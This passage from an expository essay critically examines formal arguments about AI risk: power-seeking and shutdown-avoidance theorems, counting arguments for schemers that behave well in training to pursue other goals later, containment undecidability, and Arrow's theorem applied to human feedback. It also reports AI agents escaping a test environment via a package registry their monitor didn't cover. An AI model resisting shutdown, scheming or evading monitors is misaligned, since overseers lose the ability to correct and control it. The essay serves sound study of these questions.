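| 1 | 2 | 3 | Wait |

Waiting is best in four of the six, or two thirds, but this depends on the agent being patient. An agent with γ close to 0 considers only the next state, so it compares the reward for candy with the reward for the waiting state itself, and each is higher in half of the assignments.

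The general proof works by swapping rewards. In any assignment where candy is best, swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate makes chocolate best, so the agent should wait. The swap never turns two different assignments into the same one, so at least as many assignments favour waiting as favour candy, whatever the three numbers are.

Turner and colleagues call an action optimal for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements strictly favour that action as strictly favour the alternative. They describe this as a vote among the rearrangements. For an observer who is unsure of the reward function, the same definition applies to rearrangements of her whole probability distribution. The proof requires that the options one action leads to include a copy of the options the other leads to, as chocolate is a copy of candy here.

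A single swap only guarantees at least half. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, shows that several swaps can guarantee more. In the example environment from the first paper, at least three quarters of rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. In the waiting game, if waiting can lead to n end states and all the rewards differ, candy is best in only one of every n + 1 assignments. Shutdown corresponds to the candy, and everything a machine could do if it kept running corresponds to the chocolate and hug. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

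Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it at a state s, they take a probability distribution over reward functions R and find V\*(s, γ), the highest discounted total that an agent starting from s could earn under each one. They then calculate

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't affect. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best of n rewards averages n/(n + 1). An agent that has taken the candy has no choices left, so its power is 1/2. An agent that has waited can choose between two end states, so its power is 2/3. A very patient agent at the start can choose among three, so its power is 3/4.

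The action that leads to more power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The second action is optimal with probability two thirds, so for most reward functions, going to the more powerful state is a detour.

### What a forecast adds

Forecasting the behaviour of AI systems from this theorem requires three further premises. First, training must produce policies that are optimal, or close enough to optimal for the result to still apply. Second, the distribution of the trained systems' goals must match the way reward functions are counted in the theorem. Third, power in the technical sense must amount to power over people.

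Turner and colleagues prove none of these and don't claim to. They caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. But they expect their key conclusions to generalise, and conjecture that optimal policies for patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

The philosopher David Thorstad has examined what separates the theorem from this conjecture. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges to theorems of this kind, which he calls premise shifting, the wise fool problem, designer neutrality, threat durability and amorality. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) keeps premise shifting and threat durability and adds an objection about what we can learn of an agent's motives by counting rearranged rewards.

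### Power over what?

Premise shifting means proving one claim when the argument requires another. Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that many agents will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. An argument for existential risk requires the third claim. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

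The theorem supports something closer to the first claim. Technical power measures how well an agent can expect to do by its own standards, so an agent that wants to save the whales can gain it too. Turner and colleagues point out that if an agent is certain to be rewarded only for being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. The waiting game has only one player, so 2/3 can't measure power over anyone else. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet understand formally when, or whether, seeking technical power tends to disempower other agents.

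People can't control a machine that they can't turn off, but Thorstad thinks shutdown avoidance belongs at a later stage of the argument and doesn't supply the missing link. Suppose someone claims that an AI system will try to disempower humanity, and a sceptic replies that we could simply switch it off. Evidence that the system would resist shutdown answers the sceptic, but doesn't show that the system would try to disempower anyone in the first place. Thorstad is right about the argument for existential catastrophe, but a system that resisted shutdown to pursue a harmless goal would still be a serious safety problem. Thorstad's demand for proof of a catastrophe can make the theorem seem less relevant than it would be if the other premises held.

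### Whose rewards?

The count weights every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Suppose they want an agent that takes the candy. They succeed 90% of the time, and in the other 10% the three rewards end up in random order. The agent will then take the candy with probability 0.9 + 0.1/3, or about 93%. This is consistent with the theorem, because most rearrangements of the designers' probabilities still favour waiting, but those rearrangements include cases where the designers are trying to build an agent that likes chocolate.

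Thorstad calls the failure to assume anything about designers "designer neutrality". Turner and colleagues anticipated the objection. They warn in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and they say in the discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but may find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, and if the system were powerful enough, even the 7% chance in the candy example would be too high. But the 7% comes from the assumed failure rate, and the theorem doesn't establish how often designers fail or in what way.

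In his later paper, Thorstad objects that the rearrangements are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, so we can't infer its behaviour from what it would do if somebody shuffled them. One could reply that a differently trained agent might easily have had the shuffled values. Thorstad answers with the case of a man deciding whether to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. The man values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to arrange the four numbers, 18 make one of the crimes the best option. Nobody would conclude that the man had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, or that adding more crimes to the list would raise that chance.

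The man's upbringing made some values much likelier than others, and training does the same for AI systems, though it can go wrong. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored the chests when it was put in a place with plenty of keys. Its goal was wrong but closely related to its training, whereas a random rearrangement would have been just as likely to make it want to stand in a corner. To predict power-seeking from mistakes like this, a forecaster has to show that they tend to lead to power-seeking, which can't be done by counting all possible mistakes.

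Amorality is a similar challenge. If the reward function matched the correct moral values, it would favour shutdown over harming humanity, even though most of its rearrangements might not. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent system should understand this, since existing language models already reproduce many human moral judgments. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. Its answer was that it would not give everyone tumours to speed up its research. This is good evidence of understanding but weaker evidence about motivation, because a system can give the right answer without acting on it. Thorstad accepts that a system might lack the motivation, but asks for an argument that it will do so.

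### Counting end states

The size of the majority also depends on how many end states the model contains. Suppose the candy comes in three flavours and the agent can choose one. There are now five end states, three of them candy, so taking the candy is best in 60% of assignments. An agent that doesn't care about flavours would behave as before.

In his challenge about threat durability, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a big network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

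Turner and colleagues could accept that most agents would choose Dreamland. But then the danger would be easy to remedy, because designers could offer every agent a Dreamland instead of an off switch. Turner and colleagues could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between sheep-counting states and would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but it means that the number of states no longer predicts what an agent will do, in Dreamland or anywhere else.

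A defender can say that states should be distinguished by differences that agents are likely to care about, and that there are more of these differences in the outside world than in a sheep-counting program. This is plausible, and it would explain why shutdown looks worse than most alternatives, but it is also a substantive claim about what agents value. Savage's cook likewise had to decide which differences between omelettes mattered, and he couldn't settle that from the axioms.

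### A model of resources

An earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), deals with resources more directly. As Thorstad describes it, their model divides the universe into regions. At each step an agent takes actions in the regions and moves resources between them, trying to maximise the sum of the regions' utilities. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it will strip the region of resources whenever they are useful elsewhere. If what happens in the region can change the agent's utility by at most c, the agent will still take resources from the region when doing so gains more than c.

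In their example, every region consists of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible to be 1. It can destroy a 1 in one region and use the energy to turn a 0 into a 1 in another. If each 1 is worth one unit per step where humans live and three elsewhere, each transfer out of the human region gains the agent two units per step, so it drains that region.

If the two weights were reversed, the agent would drain the other regions to benefit ours. The model leaves the weights to whoever builds the agent and gives no reason to expect them to disfavour us, so it is open to Thorstad's charge of designer neutrality. He also thinks it shifts the premise, because its result concerns trade-offs between regions, while the argument for existential risk needs a claim about the goals that agents will have. Philosophers have long discussed when it is acceptable to sacrifice some people for a larger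 total, and have proposed rules that forbid it. If designers could build in such a rule, or limit the utility that an agent can gain, the threat would not be durable. A superintelligent agent that can think only about the number of 1s is also both a wise fool and amoral.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer the point about weights by noting that an agent that gives our region a high weight still doesn't leave it alone. It turns many of the bits to 1 and burns the rest for energy. They argue that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, so we are unlikely to enjoy living in a region that the agent has pushed to an extreme. They are right that caring about a region is different from caring about it in the way its inhabitants would like. But as Thorstad says, the theorems don't show that an AI system's preferences will be independent of ours. Designers are trying to prevent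 that independence.

### Agents that are less than optimal

The theorem of Turner and colleagues assumes that the agent finds the best policy, however hard it is to find. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. The paper gives an example in which going left leads to two end states that are easy to reach. Going right leads to three, but two of them each require picking the one correct action from an astronomically large number. Under the paper's definition, the agent has more power if it goes right. A real agent would almost never find those two actions, so it has more control if it goes left.

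Thorstad's wise fool problem concerns a different simplification. He objects that these models describe an agent clever enough to overpower humanity, but represent its mind by a simple form of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Rewards attach directly to states, and nothing represents how the agent weighs reasons for and against its actions. The objection is only partly fair, because an optimal policy describes an agent's choices, and an agent with very sophisticated reasoning could make those choices. Still, reasoning can change what an agent values, and the models take those values as given.

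Turner and Tadepalli showed that the result holds even for decision procedures that aren't optimal, as long as they are retargetable, meaning that changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect them from one outcome to another. For example, an agent might choose its end state at random, with probabilities proportional to e^reward. It takes the candy 67% of the time when candy has a reward of 3, 24% when it has a reward of 2, and 9% when it has a reward of 1. This agent makes many mistakes, but it is still more likely to wait than to take the candy in the same four assignments out of six. Their theorems also cover agents that settle for a good enough outcome and agents that pick the best of a few randomly chosen plans. They don't cover an agent that takes the candy whatever the rewards are, because nothing can redirect it.

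This improvement largely removes the first bridge premise, though the other two remain. The new theorems are about counts of parameter settings, but engineers choose those settings for a purpose. Turner and Tadepalli also suggest, explicitly as speculation, that different rewards in training would give advanced systems different internal goals. Thorstad replies that this claim needs its own argument.

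### Turner's change of mind

Turner has since become one of the harshest critics of his own theorems. In May 2023, he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He has also said that he regrets the thousands of hours he spent on this work and sometimes fantasises about retracting one or both papers.

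His main complaint is that the theorems misrepresent what reward does. In the usual training methods, the reward for an action controls how much training adjusts the system's parameters to make that action more or less likely in similar situations. The procedure doesn't install the reward function in the system as something to maximise. A system that received rewards for taking candy may end up taking it out of habit, or wanting something that was always near the candy. If so, the set of possible reward functions is not a list of the goals a trained system might have.

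Turner prefers the second paper because it moves away from optimal policies and he thinks it is more likely to apply to realistic systems. In his wider criticism, he is sceptical that language models with ordinary training will start to scheme without anyone trying to make them pursue goals. He explicitly excludes systems that developers train to act autonomously, and he worries about people giving such systems large projects.

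In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the theorems to trained systems. They assume that a system learns a goal that fits the rewards it received in training, and that every such goal is equally likely. The system then enters a new situation, where it can reach only states that it never met in training. The training rewards don't constrain how the goal rewards those states, so the earlier count applies again. If the system can shut down or reach any of nine other end states, shutdown is best for about a tenth of the goals.

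Turner objected that real systems don't learn goals as if every goal that fits their training were equally likely. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese in the top right-hand corner. Most goals that fit this training have nothing to do with cheese or corners once the mazes change. But in new mazes the network tended to go to the top right and look for cheese there. If all the goals that fit were equally likely, there would have been almost no chance of that behaviour.

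Krakovna agreed that the assumption is strong and doesn't predict in detail how a network will generalise. But she replied that it may still predict a tendency to seek power, because power is useful for most goals that training might produce, including the kind that Turner describes. Another defender pointed out that a policy can maximise a reward function without representing it. This is true, but we can describe any policy as maximising something, as we saw with the twitching robot, so it doesn't show which reward functions training makes likely. Krakovna's reply would support a forecast if power were usually useful for the goals that training actually produces, and researchers would have to establish that by studying trained systems.

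The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has worked out how much follows if we assume very little about what an AI system wants. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds only that agents are somewhat biased towards keeping their options open, preserving their current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. This supports part of what Bostrom and Turner suspected. But Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might close off options, for example because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent that prefers to keep an option open won't necessarily do everything it can to make that option more secure.

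### Counting schemers

In a long report on scheming, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar argument, called a counting argument, for expecting training to produce schemers. A schemer is an AI system that behaves well in training in order to pursue some other goal later. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high rewards. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them give it a reason to perform well until it can act freely. So "more" schemers than non-schemers do well in training, and other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

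The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* replies that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. Its example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sample problems. If each number can be anything from 0 to 9,999, there are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^100,000,000 functions assign an answer to every problem. Fixing the 992 training answers still leaves 19,999^99,999,008 functions, a number with more than 430 million digits.

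Almost all of these functions give nonsense outside the training set. One chosen at random would get about 5,000 of the remaining 99,999,008 problems right. The network learned to solve problems it had never seen, although by the counting argument it should have memorised the training problems and failed on nearly everything else.

Training strongly favours some functions, including ones that generalise, over others, so we can't tell how likely training is to produce a function with a given property by counting the functions that have it. (The no-free-lunch theorem also depends on giving every function equal weight.) Turner accepts the comparison and describes his own two papers on power-seeking as irrelevant counting arguments too.

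The comparison refutes an inference, but it doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. Training could favour scheming for the same reason it favours addition, for example if a simple long-term goal were easier to learn than a complicated set of human preferences. Carlsmith's "other things being equal" allows for such considerations, but the argument then depends on them.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has argued that training may produce schemers, agrees that counting functions is a mistake. He says his own arguments were always about parameter settings, or about a mathematical rule that gives more weight to shorter programs. Counting parameter settings can give a very different answer. For example, a network that multiplies its input x by two parameters, a and b, each either 0 or 1, can compute only two functions, 0 and x. Three of the four parameter settings give 0, and only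 a = b = 1 gives x, so choosing parameters at random gives 0 with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 when choosing a function at random.

This is a better way to count, and there is some evidence that the share of parameter settings that implement a function approximates the chance that training will find it. It also avoids the comparison with addition, since functions that generalise could take up much more of the parameter space than their number suggests. But to use the argument, Hubinger would need to know how much of that space schemers take up, and he agrees with Turner that nobody understands the space well enough to make such arguments effectively. Turner also doubts that the rule about shorter programs has anything to do with neural networks. The unauthorised actions by AI agents that developers reported in 2026 may be evidence about whether AI systems seek power, but they don't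 fix an argument that infers power-seeking by counting reward functions.

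## Reading an impossibility theorem as "it cannot be done"

An impossibility theorem usually lists some conditions and proves that every method breaks at least one of them in at least one case. People often take this to mean that no method works in any case that matters. That conclusion also requires that the failures occur in cases people care about and that all the conditions are worth insisting on.

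Defenders of these theorems can reply that the theorems are useful even if those premises fail. If the conditions can't all hold, a designer has to give one up, and she can use the theorem to see what she is choosing between. If she doesn't choose, her method will still violate one of the conditions, perhaps the one she cares about most.

### Checking whether a program is safe

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) give a similar argument about safety in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Suppose a checker could read any program's code and always correctly answer "safe" or "unsafe". A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this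 program, so no such checker exists. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends Turing's result to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue that containing AI systems far more intelligent than people is impossible in principle. They imagine a program that runs another program and then harms humans if that other program stops. A method that could always predict the harm could also predict, for every program, whether it stops, which Turing proved impossible. To extend this result to superintelligence, they assume that such a system can simulate any program, takes the state of the world as its input, and has at least one operation that harms humans.

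The Max Planck Society then broadened the conclusion in a press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, announcing that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". In the abstract of the journal version, Alfonseca and colleagues make the narrower claim that "total containment" is impossible.

The word "total" matters because the paper's definition of containment requires the controller to block the system whenever it would do harm and to allow it to act in every other case. The theorem does not exclude a controller that blocks everything, or one that allows only actions it can prove harmless and so blocks some harmless ones too.

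*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, argues that engineers never need to check arbitrary programs. It points out that although no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, a programmer can easily predict the behaviour of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous".

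One of Alfonseca's own examples supports this reply. A busy beaver is a program that prints as many symbols as possible before it stops, for a given number of states. No procedure can identify them all, and in 2016 about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved. But in 2024 a group of volunteers called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem is undecidable.

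CSER's reply needs qualifying, though, because even a single program can be impossible to predict. If a program runs whatever code its users supply and can act harmfully afterwards, no checker can tell for every input whether it will do harm. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, or let it run any code but keep harmful operations out of its reach. For example, a web browser runs whatever scripts a page contains, and nobody can predict in general whether a script will stop. But if the browser gives scripts no way to delete files, its makers can still prove that no script deletes one.

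Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the system has a harmful operation available. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change has to be too general for existing methods to verify. They may be right, but this is a claim about what useful AI systems need, and computability theory doesn't support it.

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that designers should build safety in from the start instead of checking arbitrary systems afterwards. In their simplest design, a judge program inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a stock answer it approves. If the AI system always stops, every output will satisfy the judge, and nobody needs to understand how the system works. The designers give up some usefulness, and they still have to write a judge that captures what people want. The guarantee also covers only single outputs,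 so an agent that runs in a loop might do harm through a series of individually approved outputs.

### Three papers from 2026

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, treat "this program can be broken into" as a Σ1 statement, which claims that an example exists, so one successful attack proves it. No list of passed tests proves "this program is safe", because that is a Π1 statement, which covers every input and every number of steps. They show that any automated search for attacks that eventually gives up will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the AI system that suggests the attacks is.

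An impossibility theorem does not imply that nobody can prove a particular program safe. A finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs by using an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For example, suppose a counter starts at 0 and adds either 2 or 4 at each step, depending on the input. It starts even and every step keeps it even, so it can never reach 7. Such a proof covers a model of the program, and applying it to a deployed system depends on further conditions.

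Kang and Kim also concede that Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so somebody could in principle check them all. They reply that this is impossible in practice because real machines have billions of bits. This is a good reason, but it depends on the limits of computing power and doesn't follow from the theorem.

Kang and Kim's formal conclusions stay within their premises, but their account of a security breach goes beyond them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim call Turing's result the "theorem behind both" this breach and a later set of AI-generated mathematical proofs. But a single escape refutes the claim that nothing can escape, and a few passed tests can't prove it, even when a system's safety is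 decidable. The agents escaped through a package registry that the monitor didn't cover. The theorem doesn't imply that the designers had to leave that route open.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it rewrites itself. He considers rewriting rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and counts a program that never answers as unsafe. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether such a rule changes its safety status, provided that the rule depends only on what the old program computes and that a program that never answers stays unsafe after the rewrite. He grants that people can check one fixed finite system at one moment, but his conclusion that "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever" does not follow.

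Say that a program is safe if it answers every input with an even number. If the program answers 0 to the input 0, the rewriting rule replaces it with a program that answers 1 to everything. Otherwise, the rule adds 2 to every answer. This rule meets all of Gumbau Mezquita's premises, since a program that always answers 0 is safe and its successor isn't. But a program that always answers 2 becomes one that always answers 4, then 6, and so on. The program never stops changing, and induction proves that every version is safe. The error in Gumbau Mezquita's argument is the step from "no algorithm works for every program" to "no algorithm works for this sequence of programs".

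He also defines a system that has stopped changing as no longer general, so even a very capable AI system would count as narrow if it never rewrote itself. His discussion of engineering is more careful and is a good example of what defenders value in impossibility results. Allowing only a small set of rewrites limits self-improvement, but his theorem no longer applies if none of those rewrites can make a safe program unsafe. Requiring a proof before each action rules out safe actions whose proofs are too long. Rechecking the system after each rewrite makes it slower.

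Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses a different theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, output and policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for "the output complies with the policy". He proves that a fixed, sound proof system can't prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n is large enough. If it could, a short program could search through the proofs until it found such a statement and then print x. The program's length would be a constant plus roughly log n bits, so K(x) would be well below n.

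Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. But the obstacle is proving that K(x) > n, and a verifier only has to prove compliance. Suppose the policy limits a car's speed to 50, the input is a million random bits from its cameras, and the output is a speed of 30. The verifier can prove that 30 is less than 50 without proving anything about the input's complexity. If a program can check compliance, any proof system that includes basic arithmetic can prove compliance in every compliant case.

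As a remedy, he proposes that each output carry its own proof, which a checker verifies. This is sensible, but the checker is a fixed verifier by his definition, so the remedy would fail in the same cases if his corollary were true.

### Arrow's theorem and human feedback

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 is about combining several people's rankings into one. Suppose three people rank three replies from a chatbot:

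| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Bob | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, and no reply comes first. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list the conditions Arrow imposed:

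- The method works for any set of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- Its ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- If everybody prefers A to B, it ranks A above B.

Arrow proved that, with three or more alternatives, the only methods that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. Majority voting fails only the second condition, and only for some groups. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that there can be no cycle if the replies differ only in length and everybody prefers replies closer to their own favourite length. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then gives a transitive ranking.

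Developers face a similar problem when they train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Typically, people compare pairs of replies, and the developers fit a reward model that scores each reply, then train the language model to produce high-scoring replies. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, uses Arrow's theorem to argue that there is no unique democratic voting rule for this, and concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

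In his own example, 30% of people rank three replies 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. The majority preferences form a cycle, since 55% prefer 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. But it is still possible to fit a reward model. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a reply with score r beats a reply with score s with probability 1/(1 + exp(s − r)). If people compare all pairs equally often and the scores can take any value, the fitted scores rank replies by the share of comparisons they win. Reply 2 wins 60%, reply 3 wins 47.5% and reply 1 wins 42.5%, so the ranking is 2, 3, 1.

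Numerical scores always give a complete and transitive ranking, and pooling everyone's answers avoids a dictator. With unrestricted scores, the fit also respects unanimous preferences, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate independence. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, and the developers add B′, a slightly worse copy of B. The 60% rank them A, B, B′, and the rest rank them B, B′, A. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B now wins 70% because it always beats its copy. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

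This problem is realistic because a chatbot often produces several very similar replies. Ranking replies by the share of comparisons they win is the same as using the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each position in a ranking. Conitzer and colleagues note that this rule is especially vulnerable to copies. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reweighting the comparisons can make the fit robust to copies. Conitzer and colleagues draw the general lesson from Arrow's theorem that the independence condition has to be weakened. This leaves many methods to choose from, and in their example with 23 voters, three well-known rules produce three different rankings.

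Developers could also ask people to rate each reply from 0 to 10 and average the ratings. This method produces a transitive ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, and its ranking of A and B depends only on their own ratings. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem, which covers only methods that take rankings as input. But averaging requires that one person's 7 mean the same as another's, and that people not adjust their ratings to the other replies on offer. It also rewards exaggeration. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person privately rates a reply 3 and two others rate it 6, for an average of 5. The first person can lower the average to 4, closer to her own rating, by reporting 0. Using the median would remove this incentive, because it is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0.

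Mishra's claim that universal alignment is impossible rests mainly on a theorem by Amartya Sen. Sen proved that no method that handles all possible preferences can both respect unanimous preferences and give two people the final say over one pair of options each. Mishra illustrates this with three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). One person ranks them 3, 1, 2 and another ranks them 2, 3, 1.

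With these rankings, there is no conflict. Both people prefer 3 to 1, and if the second person has the final say between 2 and 3, the result is 2, 3, 1. A conflict would arise if the second person's ranking were 1, 2, 3. Both people would then prefer 1 to 2, the second person would put 2 above 3, and the first person, with the final say between 1 and 3, would put 3 above 1. Sen's theorem shows that such conflicts can occur, but Mishra's claim that any system trained with RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension" doesn't follow from it.

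Mishra recommends separate AI systems for groups with different values. This means giving up the requirement that one system serve everybody, which is reasonable to consider. Conitzer and colleagues discuss the same option but warn that it could divide people unnecessarily and that systems with different goals might conflict.

### When reward models have to be simple

More recent work has tested whether particular ways of fitting rewards satisfy the axioms. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the score of a reply is a weighted sum of its features. It proves that, under this restriction, the Bradley–Terry model and many similar methods can rank one reply above another that everybody prefers.

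A small example, based on the three replies with which their proof begins, shows how this can happen. Each reply has a level of detail and a level of courtesy:

| | Detail | Courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.999 | 1.001 |

For 60% of people, each unit of detail is worth 1 and each unit of courtesy is worth 5, so they rank the replies A, B, D, C from best to worst. For the other 40%, a unit of detail is worth −2 and a unit of courtesy is worth 1, so they rank them D, C, B, A. Everybody prefers D to C, but the fitted weights of about 0.20 for detail and 0.10 for courtesy put C above D. The model has only two weights, and they depend almost entirely on the much larger differences between these two replies and the other two.

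The same methods can also fail to produce the ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when a weighted sum could produce it. Ge and colleagues conclude that the usual practice is "flawed from an axiomatic viewpoint". But they also construct a different rule using weighted sums that always respects unanimity and finds that majority ranking whenever a weighted sum can produce it. So the impossibility applies to a family of fitting methods, not to linear rewards as such. How far it applies to real reward models is less clear, because developers usually also train the network that computes the features. This makes the scores more flexible than the theorem assumes, though still not unrestricted.

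*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that violates these two axioms less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model, including on data with cycles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some connections between voting theory and training as still "preprint-level rather than settled practice". *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that people are voting on settings of a model's many parameters, whereas classical voting theory deals with a list of separate options.

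### Inferring values from behaviour

An AI system might infer people's values from what they do. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that this doesn't work without assumptions about how people make decisions, even if the system knows what a person would do in every situation.

They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents her values, and a planner, which turns values into behaviour. Many different combinations produce the same behaviour. Suppose Paul smokes every day and says that he wants to stop:

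| Planner | Values |
|---|---|
| Gives in to temptation | Wants to stop smoking |
| Perfectly rational | Wants to smoke and to say that he wants to stop |
| Always does the worst thing by his own standards | Wants the opposite of all this |
| Acts in the same way whatever he values | Wants nothing at all |

All four explanations predict exactly the same actions, so watching Paul for longer won't show which one is right. Asking him won't either, because his answer is more behaviour for the explanations to fit.

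When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this won't reliably identify Paul's values. A program that describes his true planner and reward function needs only a few more instructions to compute his behaviour. Another short program can then turn that behaviour into the "perfectly rational" explanation, as Shah did for the twitching robot, by rewarding whatever Paul does and nothing else. The false explanation is therefore at most a fixed amount longer than the true one, however complicated Paul is. It may well be shorter, since it doesn't have to describe which parts of his behaviour are mistakes.

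A critic could answer that a fixed difference might still matter, because if each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. This penalty would help if the true explanation were the shorter one, but nobody has given a good reason to expect that.

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorem for machine learning. If every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on cases they haven't seen. Suppose a learner knows that three objects are red and has to guess whether a fourth is red or blue. Both colours are consistent with the data and equally likely, so "guess the same colour again" and "guess the other colour" are each right half the time.

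This theorem shows that no learning method is better than any other when results are averaged over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern. People sometimes quote it without that condition. But the problems people want to solve usually do have patterns, so a preference for simple rules can help a great deal. It helps less with identifying Paul's values, because the competing explanations all predict the same behaviour. Accurate predictions therefore can't show which explanation is right.

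An AI system may still be able to learn what people value despite the theorem, but Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that it needs what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. Researchers already make such assumptions. Much of the work on inferring rewards treats people as rational apart from random errors, as the off-switch game did with its error curve. In 2016, Owain Evans and colleagues instead assumed particular kinds of mistake, such as false beliefs and giving in to temptation. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data, but they still had to assume either that people were close to rational or that people's rewards were known in some tasks.

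Few people would believe that Paul is perfectly rational, and hardly anyone would believe that he always does the worst thing by his own standards. Most would probably count his regret after smoking as some evidence that he wants to stop. If someone regrets taking a risk only because it turned out badly, they might disagree about whether her regret shows that she made a mistake. To infer her values, an AI system would need an assumption about when regret indicates a mistake, and its designers would have to defend that assumption on grounds other than how well it predicts her behaviour.

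## Machine-checked proofs and the systems they describe

Checking every step of a derivation by computer catches some of the mistakes described so far. For example, Hasan's theorem about verifiers was correct, but a proof checker would have rejected the false corollary he drew from it. Once a checker has accepted a derivation, anyone who still doubts the conclusion has to look for a false premise or a misreading of the conclusion.

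### What a proof checker verifies

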